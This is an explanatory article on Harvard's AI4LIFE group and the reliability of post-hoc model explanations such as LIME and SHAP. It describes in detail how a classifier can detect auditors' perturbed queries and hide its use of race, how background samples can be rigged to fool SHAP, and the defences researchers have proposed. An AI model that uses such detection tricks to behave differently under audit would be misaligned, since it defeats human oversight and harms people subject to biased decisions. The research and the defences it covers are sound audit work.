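# The Harvard trustworthy machine learning group on the reliability of post-hoc explanations

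## The group and the explanation methods it tests

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction, produced by a separate procedure after the prediction is made. For example, if a bank rejects a loan application based on a model's score, a second program might probe the model and list the applicant's short credit history as the factor that counted most against her. Researchers devised such programs for black boxes, models whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow, either because the model has too many parameters or because its owner keeps them secret. Many of these programs produce feature attributions, which assign each feature of the input (such as income, age, a word, or a patch of an image) a number for its contribution to that one prediction.

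AI4LIFE is a research group at Harvard University led by the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju. It says it studies the interpretability, fairness, privacy and reliability of AI models. A central question for the group is whether people can rely on post-hoc explanations, and its best-known papers are about explanations that look sound but are wrong.

### Lakkaraju and her collaborators

Lakkaraju finished her doctorate at Stanford in 2018 and came to Harvard that November as a postdoctoral fellow. She has been an assistant professor there since January 2020, with appointments in the Business School and the Department of Computer Science. Harvard SEAS's directory entry, *Hima Lakkaraju*, describes the computer science appointment as an affiliation. A speaker's biography for her Network Science Institute talk, *On the Statistical Foundations of Auditing and Accountability in Modern ML Systems*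 (2026), also lists her as a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google. Her earlier research was as much about human decisions as about machines. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which she wrote with Jon Kleinberg and three other colleagues, compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. She also built models that a person can read in full, and in 2019 she published an explanation method, the kind of tool the group criticizes.

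The same researchers recur across the papers. Dylan Slack, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, and Sameer Singh worked with Lakkaraju and Sophie Hilgard on attacks against explanation methods. Singh is also one of the three inventors of LIME, the first method they attacked. Chirag Agarwal and Suraj Srinivas, both former postdoctoral fellows, and the former doctoral students Satyapriya Krishna and Tessa Han wrote much of the work that compares methods. Martin Pawelczyk has concentrated on recourse (the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one), and Usha Bhalla on explanations that draw on a model's internal activations. Lakkaraju's entry in ML Anthology, an online bibliography of machine-learning research, lists 71 publications, the latest from 2026.

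Lakkaraju lists funding for the group's work that includes a $550,664 grant from the US National Science Foundation, $600,000 from a Harvard institute and $600,000 from Google. She also lists smaller sums from Amazon, JP Morgan, Adobe and Bayer, computing credit from OpenAI and a fellowship from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Several of these companies build or use the kinds of models the group examines. From June 2021 to November 2022, Lakkaraju also advised Fiddler AI, a firm that sells tools for monitoring and explaining models.

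In 2020 she co-founded the Trustworthy ML Initiative, a network for researchers on explainability, fairness, privacy and robustness. Its founders say they started it because newcomers had no guide to the large body of earlier work and early-career researchers had trouble getting noticed. The initiative collects courses and textbooks, and it began with a fortnightly online seminar. The announcement by Lakkaraju, Hooker and colleagues lists Zachary Lipton and Cynthia Rudin among the speakers, two of the most prominent sceptics about post-hoc explanations of black boxes.

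### What people hoped explanations would do

In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for the Schmidt Sciences fellowship programme, Lakkaraju argues that people need explanations because models make mistakes. A doctor or loan officer remains accountable for a decision even when a model has recommended it. Since the model is right only most of the time, they have to know when to overrule it, and for that they need to know the factors behind its output. Lakkaraju also answers the objection that human decision-makers rarely explain themselves either. She says that one bad decision-maker can make only so many bad decisions, whereas a state or a whole country may adopt the same automated tool. And people do demand reasons from other people when the stakes are high, for instance when a patient sues a hospital.

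The same reasoning applies to judges who see risk scores and regulators who look for discrimination. An auditor who cannot read a lender's model can still run an explanation method on it and see whether race or sex receives a large attribution.

There was some early evidence that explanations can reveal a model's faults. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Ten of the students said they trusted the model. After they saw explanations that highlighted the patches of snow, only three did, and the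 number who named snow as a feature the model might be using rose from 12 to 25. The study was small, the fault was planted and very visible, and nobody was trying to conceal anything. But the explanations succeeded in teaching the students something true about the model that they couldn't tell from its accuracy.

Lawmakers have also asked for explanations, without specifying a technique. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice read this as a duty to explain the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems, such as those that score credit or sort job applications, to a clear and meaningful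 explanation from the organisation that used the system. It must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The December 2027 date covers the uses to which Article 86 refers, so the right probably has little practical force before then. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific principal reasons in an adverse-action notice. Lakkaraju told AI2050 that the tools to meet these laws' goals do not yet exist.

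### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in the wolf study. It needs no access to the inside of the model. The idea is that a model may be very complicated as a whole and still behave almost like a straight line in the neighbourhood of one input, much as a small piece of a curve looks straight. LIME finds that line and reports its slopes. For one applicant, it proceeds as follows:

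1. It makes perturbations, altered copies of her data. In a table it draws new values for the features; in a text it deletes words; in an image it greys out patches.
2. It sends every copy to the black box and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, counting the errors on nearby copies more heavily, and keeps only a few features.
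5. It presents the coefficients of that linear model as the explanation.

In symbols, with f for the black box, x for the applicant, z for a perturbed copy and g for a candidate linear model, LIME picks the g that minimises

Σ π(x, z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the perturbed copies. The squared term is the simple model's error on one copy. The factor π(x, z) is the proximity weight, usually exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) is a complexity penalty, in practice a cap on the number of features with nonzero coefficients.

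A small example shows what the weights do. Suppose income, in thousands, is the only feature, and the applicant earns 40 and receives a score of 0.30. Copies of her with incomes of 35, 45 and 80 score 0.25, 0.35 and 0.95. If the copy at 80 has a weight close to zero, the best line has a slope of 0.010, meaning that each additional thousand near her present income adds about 0.01 to her score. If all four points have equal weight, the slope is 0.016. The applicant could be given either figure for the same model, depending on the kernel width, which somebody has to choose because the theory does not supply it.

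### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a coalition's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. The members join one at a time, and each member's share is the amount they add on arrival, averaged over every possible order of arrival. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied this method to predictions, treating the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

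Take a model with two features, income and credit history, where 1 means that the applicant's own value is in place and 0 means that a reference value stands in for it. With neither in place the model gives f(0,0) = 0.2. With income alone it gives f(1,0) = 0.6, with history alone f(0,1) = 0.3, and with both f(1,1) = 0.9. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Credit history adds |
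|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Credit history first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The attributions are 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to the 0.7 gap between the applicant's score of 0.9 and the reference score of 0.2. Separately, the two features raise the score by 0.4 and 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.7. The averaging splits the extra 0.2 equally between them.

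For d features, with F the set of all of them and v(S) the model's output when only the features in the set S are in place, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave i out, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Lundberg and Lee argued for this formula by proving that no other additive attribution meets three conditions they thought reasonable. One is that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline. Another is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination as before, its attribution must not fall.

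Two practical problems remain. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, and the number of combinations doubles with each feature, so that 20 features already give more than a million. KernelSHAP, the version that works on any black box, handles the first problem with a background dataset, a sample of other people's records. To compute v(S) it keeps the applicant's values for the features in S, fills in the others from each background record in turn, and averages the model's outputs. For the second problem it samples combinations instead of trying them all, and fits a weighted linear model to the results, as LIME does. The weight of a combination of s features is

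(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of combinations of that size. With four features, a combination of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a combination of two gets 1/8. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with the empty and full combinations held exactly, the regression returns the Shapley values. With a limited sample it returns an estimate of them.

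If a model ignores race, race gets a Shapley value of exactly zero under this procedure, but an auditor cannot conclude from a zero that the model ignores race. Race might raise the score by 0.1 in one order of arrival and lower it by 0.1 in the other, and the average would be zero even though the model used race both times. A person's attribution for income also depends on whether the reference background consists of rich or poor applicants.

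When SHAP fills in features with values from other records, it can also create unrealistic applicants. For example, it may combine one applicant's age of 19 with another's 25 years of employment, and the model evaluates the result like any other record. LIME's perturbations have the same defect, and the group's attack on both methods depends on it.

### Gradient-based methods

When the auditor can see inside the model, and the model is a smooth function such as a neural network, she can calculate the slopes directly. The simplest gradient-based method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature at the applicant's data point. A large derivative means that a tiny change in the feature would change the output a lot. Calculating the derivatives takes about as much computation as one extra pass through the network. However, they only describe how the model behaves very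 close to that data point. If income is already so high that more of it makes no difference, the slope for income is zero, even if income is the whole reason for the good score.

Daniel Smilkov and colleagues at Google proposed SmoothGrad in 2017 to reduce noise in gradient-based explanations. An image classifier's gradient can change sharply between inputs that look identical to a person, which makes the maps of important pixels speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. The user chooses the amount of noise, which plays a role similar to LIME's kernel width.

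Integrated Gradients, by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan (2017), deals with the flat slopes. It picks a baseline input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input. Along the way it averages the gradient for each feature, and then multiplies that average by the distance the feature has travelled. For a feature i, with x′ for the baseline, the attribution is

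(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients attributions, like Shapley values, sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. A feature that affected the output early on the path from the baseline to the input still receives attribution, even if its gradient is near zero by the end.

In the loan example, the function f(a, b) = 0.2 + 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.2ab, with a for income and b for credit history, matches all four outputs given above. At the applicant's own point, (1, 1), the plain gradient is 0.6 for income and 0.3 for history. SmoothGrad with symmetric noise gives the same pair, because the function's slopes change at a constant rate. Integrated Gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives 0.5 and 0.2, which are the Shapley values. Both pairs are correct, but the first measures how sensitive the score is to a small further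 change in each feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributed to the score's difference from the baseline. A loan officer who sees only a bar chart headed "feature importance" cannot tell which pair it shows.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be calculated correctly and still mislead its reader. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, from plausibility, the degree to which it seems right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged their colleagues to keep the two apart, because many studies had asked people whether they liked an explanation and taken the answer as evidence about the model.

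The snow in the wolf pictures is a faithful but implausible explanation, since no zoologist would identify a wolf by the ground it stands on. Its implausibility alerted the students. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous. Lakkaraju described an example to AI2050. Doctors find the reasons that language models give for medical predictions convincing, because they are the factors doctors would use themselves. Yet when researchers change the values of those factors, the prediction stays the same. She does not find this surprising. The models have learned from medical texts and human ratings what a doctor would say, so they can give a good reason without using it to make the prediction.

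Faithfulness is harder to measure than plausibility, which researchers can easily measure by asking people. Nobody has the correct explanation of a true black box to compare against, so researchers either build models whose workings they already know or change the feature that the explanation names and observe the output. But the changed input may be a record that could not occur in reality, and the model's behaviour on such a record means little.

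### Doubts before 2020

Several researchers had questioned post-hoc explanations before the Harvard group published its attacks. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), argued that "interpretability" covered several different aims that papers seldom stated, and warned that explanations optimised to please readers may mislead them. Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that some popular methods still drew almost the same maps of important pixels, so those maps could hardly have depended on what the network had learned. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, in *Fairwashing* (2019), showed that a company with an unfair model can search through simple rule lists that imitate it and present one that looks much fairer. Rudin went furthest, arguing that high-stakes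 decisions call for models people can read in the first place.

The dishonest company in *Fairwashing* chooses the explanation itself. A regulator could try to prevent that by running LIME or SHAP herself, with the company supplying only access to the model.

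## A classifier that hides its use of race from LIME and SHAP

A regulator who runs the explanation method herself is still querying a model that the company wrote. If the model could distinguish the altered records that LIME and SHAP send it from real cases, it could handle the two differently. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built such a model. It decided real cases by race or gender alone, but LIME and SHAP usually attributed its decisions to a harmless feature.

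### The company and the auditor

The researchers imagine a company that wants to use a biased classifier for bail, parole or credit decisions. The classifier is a black box to customers and regulators, who will probably reject it if they find that it discriminates. The company has a sample of real records like those the classifier will be used on. If the company can tell an auditor's queries from ordinary cases, it doesn't need to know when an audit is taking place.

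LIME's perturbed copies are fairly easy to tell from real records because LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, so a copy of a defendant may end up with 2.7 previous convictions. Slack and colleagues perturbed the records of real defendants as LIME does, mixed the copies with the originals, and reduced all the features to two dimensions with principal component analysis, a standard technique for plotting complicated data. Even in two dimensions, the copies lay in a very different pattern from the originals.

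### Two rules and a detector

The company builds its classifier in four steps:

1. It perturbs every record in its sample, using the same procedure as the explanation method it wants to fool.
2. It labels the originals as real and the copies as perturbed, except for any copy that happens to match an original.
3. It trains a detector to tell the two apart. The researchers used a random forest, a standard method that takes a vote among many decision trees, in this case 100.
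4. It joins the detector to two decision rules, a biased rule f and a harmless rule ψ.

The combined classifier e is then

e(x) = f(x) if the detector classes x as real, and e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise.

When LIME explains a decision about a real defendant, it fits its linear model almost entirely to ψ's outputs for perturbed copies of the defendant's data. The linear model may describe ψ very accurately, but ψ had no part in the decision.

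### What happened on three datasets

The first dataset, COMPAS, contains records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica collected the records to examine a risk score used by American courts. Just over half of the defendants are African-American. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, 69% of them men. The researchers built each attack on 90% of the records and tested it on the other 10%, so the German Credit results are based on about 100 people.

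The researchers made the biased rule as extreme as possible. On COMPAS, it classed every African-American defendant as high risk and nobody else. On Communities and Crime it used only the community's racial make-up, and on German Credit only the applicant's gender. The harmless rule used a decoy feature, which was invented and unrelated to race for COMPAS and Communities and Crime. For German Credit, the decoy was a real feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. In some runs, the harmless rule used two invented decoys and made a positive prediction when exactly one of them was 1.

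| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, one decoy: decoy ranked first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP, one decoy: sensitive feature displaced from first place | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP, two decoys: sensitive feature displaced from first place | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Agreement with the biased rule, version built against LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement with the biased rule, version built against SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

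The first three rows give the share of held-out records on which the attack worked. The last two give the share on which the combined classifier made the same decision the biased rule would have made alone.

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and the decoy zero before the attack. After the attack, race had 0.0 and the decoy 0.42. The other features averaged zero both times. In a similar example with SHAP, the attribution for race shrank a great deal but did not vanish. Race still ranked first in the SHAP explanations for about one COMPAS defendant in six, even with a single decoy. These SHAP results are weaker than Slack and colleagues claim in their introduction, which says the explanations flagged the sensitive feature as important for none of the test cases.

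The attack on LIME still worked with two decoys. The decoys ranked first and second for nearly every record, and race came third about as often as any other feature. The attack on SHAP became weaker, which Slack and colleagues attribute to the rule that SHAP's values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction for the background data. If that gap is 0.5, a single decoy that determines the answer by itself receives the whole 0.5. If the answer instead depends on whether exactly one of two decoys is 1, neither decoy is informative without the other, and the Shapley calculation gives each of them 0.25. Race then needs only a little over 0.25 to come first, and it can receive that much when the detector misclassifies some perturbed copies as real records.

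The detector makes such mistakes more often with SHAP, because SHAP's copies keep some of the person's own values and are therefore more realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer rebuilt the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023). Their detectors separated real records from LIME's copies with 99% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), but from SHAP's copies with only 71% to 85%. The classifiers built against SHAP agreed less often with the biased rule because they applied the harmless rule to any real record that the detector mistook for a copy. On Communities and Crime, the company would have lost a quarter of the biased decisions it wanted.

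Slack and colleagues also varied the detector's quality on COMPAS. They measured it by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of perturbed records that the detector catches, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. LIME was hard to fool with a poor detector but very easy to fool once the score passed 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45 and improved gradually, but it hid race completely only with a very accurate detector. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the COMPAS experiments in *SHLIME* (2025) and obtained nearly identical results, but they used mostly the original code, so their work confirms the calculations more than it tests the idea independently.

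An auditor cannot defeat these attacks by adjusting the settings of LIME or SHAP. The attack on LIME worked equally well across a wide range of kernel widths and with a different measure of distance. The attack on SHAP still worked when the number of background points changed from 10 to 5 or 15, and it worked better with a background of zeros. The choice of method matters more, because classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP fooled LIME only some of the time.

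These experiments prove that a model can decide by race alone and still receive explanations that don't reveal it, so a clean explanation doesn't guarantee a fair model. They don't show that ordinary models behave this way. The researchers designed the concealment on purpose and did not look for it in any lender's or court's software. If LIME or SHAP does rank race at the top, an auditor still has a good reason to investigate, since a company has no motive to fake that result.

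### Perturbations that look like real records

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare the attack to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. Because the attack depends on unrealistic copies, they replaced the random noise with data generators, which learn how features go together in the training data and produce new records with the same patterns. A good generator will seldom combine an age of 19 with 25 years of employment, so the detector has more difficulty telling the copies from real records.

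They tested three generators, and to make the test hard they let the attacker train the detector with the same generators. Two of the three made LIME considerably harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit. Neither helped much on Communities and Crime, probably because many of its 100 features are shares of the same population and must add up to one. The generators did not reproduce such strict relations well, and a detector can learn to spot the violations. The third, a neural network, made LIME easier to fool, which the researchers attributed to poorly chosen settings. SHAP improved most with a generator built from random trees, but remained less robust than the improved LIME. An older Shapley-value method called IME, which samples the values directly without fitting a linear model, was already quite hard to fool.

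Even on models with no attack built in, the improved LIME gave considerably different explanations from the original, whereas the improved SHAP hardly differed from ordinary SHAP. An auditor also needs the training data to build a good generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee access to it for sensitive models. But an auditor needs only a few records on which race ranks as the most important feature to raise an alarm. In their COMPAS tests, enough such records remained even when the attacker used the harmless rule only when very sure that an input was a perturbed copy.

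Other researchers have tried the same idea in different ways. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Saito and colleagues produced LIME's copies with a generative adversarial network, a type of neural network that learns to imitate data. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021), Ghalebikesabi and colleagues proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which fills in missing features mainly from people who resemble the applicant. This keeps the copies closer to real data. Over ten runs, the 2020 attack affected Neighbourhood SHAP less than it affected KernelSHAP. But comparing an applicant with similar people answers a narrower question than comparing them with the whole population. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that nobody had established whether the new attributions are as good as SHAP's in other respects.

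### Catching the switch between rules

Carmichael and Scheirer took a different approach. They left the copies unrealistic and looked for signs that the model was treating them differently. Their auditor collects realistic records of her own and notes the model's decision on each. She then checks whether the decision on any further record fits the decisions on its nearest neighbours. The score is

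s = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision and d_other the distance to neighbours with the opposite one. If those distances are 1 and 3, the score is 3/4 and the decision looks normal. If they are 3 and 1, it is 1/4, and the record has received a different answer from the people it most resembles. A combined classifier produces many such low scores on perturbed copies, because a decoy decides them while race has decided the neighbours.

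To judge a whole model, the auditor compares the scores on real records with the scores on perturbed ones and summarizes the gap in a single number. This number should be close to zero for a model that applies the same rule to both and higher for a model that switches rules. The researchers tested this on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues used, with five attacks against each explanation method.

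| Gap between real and perturbed records | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| LIME, German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| SHAP, COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| SHAP, German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

The auditor must choose a threshold above which she calls a model dishonest. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every attack without a false alarm. For LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did, because an honest model reached 0.11 on one dataset and a dishonest one reached only 0.12 on another. Carmichael and Scheirer got these ranges from their results, but a real auditor would have to set her threshold before knowing whether the model was dishonest, and with LIME she would have almost no room for error.

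Their method can also repair an explanation. It discards perturbed copies with abnormal scores and draws new ones until it has enough. They graded each explanation by how high it ranked the features the model really used. On COMPAS, LIME scored 0.31 without an attack, 0.10 under the attack with two decoys, and 0.31 again after the repair.

The defence needs realistic records, which can be expensive to collect, and many queries, which can make the company suspicious. Carmichael and Scheirer did not consider a company that uses the harmless rule only occasionally. It's also unclear how often the test would wrongly flag a complicated model with no hidden rule. The decision rules in these experiments were very simple, and a complicated model may well behave erratically on records that could never occur.

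### Combining methods

Another defence uses the fact that an attack on one method often fails against another. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes an example in which altering an image to change one method's explanation had much less effect on the average of three methods. In 2025, Chauhan and colleagues applied the same idea to LIME and SHAP by multiplying the values the two methods gave each feature. On COMPAS, the accuracy of the combined explanation stayed above 0.8 until the attacker's detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75, and then fell gradually.

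However, they tested the combination only with detectors trained against LIME or SHAP alone. They acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a detector aimed at the combination, and that building one was beyond the scope of their project. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which proposes a new explanation method, has a similar gap. It claims that the method is invulnerable to the 2020 attack after tests that closely follow the original set-up, but the models it describes were designed to mislead SHAP and LIME. Slack and colleagues had already found that a model built to fool LIME does not fool SHAP, so a method that resists an attack designed for other methods may still be vulnerable to one designed for it.

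### Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations

In the same year as the attack, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) worked on more robust explanations in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*. The paper begins with a model that has two perfectly correlated features, x₁ and x₂, and outputs yes when x₂ is at least zero. An explanation with the rule "yes when x₁ is at least zero" matches all of the model's decisions but uses the wrong feature. The error becomes visible only when the correlation breaks, for instance because a hospital starts to use the model on patients from another region.

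Their method, ROPE, therefore looks for an explanation that holds up under the worst shift in the data within certain limits. With B for the black box, E for a candidate explanation and ℓ for the error between their outputs, it chooses the E that minimises

average over x of [ max over δ of ℓ( E(x + δ), B(x + δ) ) ]

Here δ is a change to the features, limited both for each feature and in total. In the example, a δ that moves x₂ below zero and leaves x₁ alone exposes the false explanation. The researchers also proved that if the quantity above is at most ε, then a permitted change to a single feature alters the explanation's output and the model's output by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

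They tested ROPE on about 31,000 bail cases from two states, 19,000 school records from two districts and 22,000 patient records from two counties. In each test they built explanations of a neural network using one place's data, then measured how often the explanations still matched the network on the other's. Agreement fell by 12% to 19% for LIME and SHAP, by 21% to 23% for MUSE, an earlier method of Lakkaraju's, and by 0% to 7% for ROPE. Some of ROPE's stability came with a weaker match to the network. On the bail data, a single ROPE regression for the whole population matched it on only 61% of cases, against 79% for LIME. A version with a separate set of rules for each subgroup matched it on 82% of cases in the first state and 77% in the second, better than LIME in both.

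ROPE protects against coincidences in the data, provided that the model applies the same rule to every query. Lakkaraju and colleagues did not test it on a model designed to deceive, and there is reason to think such a model could evade it too. Like LIME and SHAP, ROPE learns from the model's outputs on altered records, and a model that detected those records could return harmless outputs for them.

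### Counting outcomes, and tampering with the background data

A regulator could also ignore the explanations and count decisions. The combined classifier is built to discriminate against real people, so a regulator who obtained its real decisions on COMPAS defendants would see that it rated nearly all African-Americans as high risk and hardly anyone else. No detector can hide this if the records are genuine and the regulator knows each person's race.

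But counting shows only that groups fare differently, and sometimes there is a legitimate reason. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) give the example of a job that involves carrying heavy objects. An employer who selects for strength will hire more men even if he ignores sex. To find out whether a model uses sex itself or only strength, auditors turn back to attributions. In the paper's scenario, an auditor has found a disparity, the company blames it on acceptable features, and the auditor uses SHAP to check.

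She does so by explaining the predictions for members of the disadvantaged group, using members of the advantaged group as the background data, and averaging the attributions over all the pairs. The averages add up to the difference between the two groups' mean predictions, so each feature receives a share of the disparity. To protect privacy, the company sends only a sample of its records from each group, and the auditor runs SHAP on those samples.

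The company leaves the model alone and manipulates the sample. Each background record produces its own attribution for the sensitive feature, and the final figure is the average of these. The company can therefore reduce the figure by choosing more of the background records that make it small. To avoid being obvious, it picks selection weights ω that minimise

β · Σ ωⱼ Φₛ(zⱼ) + λ · W(ω)

Φₛ(zⱼ) is the sensitive feature's attribution when record zⱼ is the background, and β is +1 or −1, whichever makes the original sum positive. W(ω) measures how much the model's predictions on the chosen records differ from its predictions on the whole group, and λ sets the weight the company gives to that difference. The auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone, so she can test statistically whether the sample's outputs look like a random draw. The company can run the same tests beforehand and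 discard any selection that would probably fail.

Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 such attacks with samples of 200 records. The median reduction in the sensitive feature's attribution was about 90% on COMPAS and on a Portuguese bank's marketing data. It was about 50% on Communities and Crime and on Adult Income, which uses American census data. One attack on each of these two datasets also reached 90%. In one Adult Income example, gender moved from the largest negative attribution to sixth place. The statistical tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

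The realistic perturbations and anomaly scores described above were designed for a model that switches between two rules, which this model doesn't do. The attack requires the company to choose the background sample, so a regulator could defeat it by drawing those records at random from the full data.

Later work has found even less conspicuous methods. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary data preparation choices, such as how to group ages into brackets or encode race, can change the importance that SHAP assigns to a feature. A company could use such choices to obscure discrimination, and intent would be hard to prove because analysts routinely make the same choices for innocent reasons.

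Outcome counts can also be manipulated. Fukuchi and colleagues showed in 2020 that the designer of an unfair model can select a set of records on which the model looks fair, and Laberge and colleagues later adopted their sampling technique. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) reports an attack that defeats both kinds of audit at once. The attack moved the group-fairness measures of AI Fairness 360, a widely known auditing toolkit, close to their ideal values. On a diabetes dataset from Bangladesh, it also reduced SHAP's attribution for the protected feature to practically zero. An auditor who checks both outcomes and explanations still has to make sure that the company has not tampered with the data behind either.

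## Misleading explanations and the trust of the people who read them

Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP can explain a biased model without revealing its bias, but they did not check whether such an explanation would persuade anyone. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested this by building a bail model that used race and gender, preparing several explanations of it, and asking law students whether they would deploy it. The model had no detector or second rule, so the deception lay entirely in the choice of explanation, as in *Fairwashing*.

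### A postcode in place of race

An explanation can reproduce nearly all of a model's decisions without mentioning the feature that produced them. Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants, 400 of them Black, and a model classes every Black defendant as risky and everyone else as safe. If 390 of the Black defendants and 10 of the others live in one postcode, the rule "risky if the defendant lives in that postcode" matches the model for 980 of the 1,000. It differs from the model only for the 10 Black defendants who live elsewhere and the 10 other defendants who live in the postcode.

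Researchers call this rate of agreement fidelity. The postcode rule has a fidelity of 98%, yet it is unfaithful, because the model doesn't use the postcode. Someone with access to the model could find this out by changing only the race on a record, which would change the model's answer but not the rule's. A judge who has only the rule and the 98% figure can't make that check.

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. Their proof uses two features that always have the same value, like x₁ and x₂ in the ROPE paper. They also proved a more general result for features that are only roughly interchangeable. They assume that readers accept an explanation if it includes the features readers want, leaves out the ones they object to, and disagrees with the model on at most a share ε₊ of cases. A model or explanation is "acceptable" if it meets the two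 conditions about features.

Let L(F, G) be the share of cases on which F and G disagree, and let

- B be the biased black box and E its best simple explanation, whatever features that uses;
- B₊ be the acceptable model closest to B;
- E′ be the best simple explanation of B₊, and E₊ the best one that is also acceptable.

Two quantities measure what is lost by avoiding the prohibited feature. One is ε_R = L(B₊, B), which is small when other features can stand in for race. The other is ε_A = L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊), which should also be small, since B₊ doesn't use race in the first place. (The paper prints this subtraction the other way round, apparently by mistake.) The result is

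L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

If the right-hand side is no more than ε₊, readers will accept E₊ and trust a model they would have rejected. The proof uses the fact that if F disagrees with G on 2% of cases and G disagrees with H on 3%, then F disagrees with H on at most 5%. So E₊ disagrees with B at most ε_R more often than it disagrees with B₊. E₊ matches B₊ as well as E′ does, to within ε_A, and E′ matches B₊ at least as well as E does. Finally, E disagrees with B₊ at most ε_R more often than it disagrees with B.

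In the bail example, the best explanation states the rule about race, so L(E, B) is zero. If readers don't object to postcodes, the postcode rule is both B₊ and E₊, which makes ε_R 0.02 and ε_A zero. The theorem then guarantees that there is an acceptable explanation that disagrees with the model on at most 4% of cases, and the postcode rule disagrees on 2%.

### How the researchers built the rules

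Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew the bail process in depth and 31 said they had some familiarity with it. The data covered about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each. The students marked which features a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list of features to leave out, and the students most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

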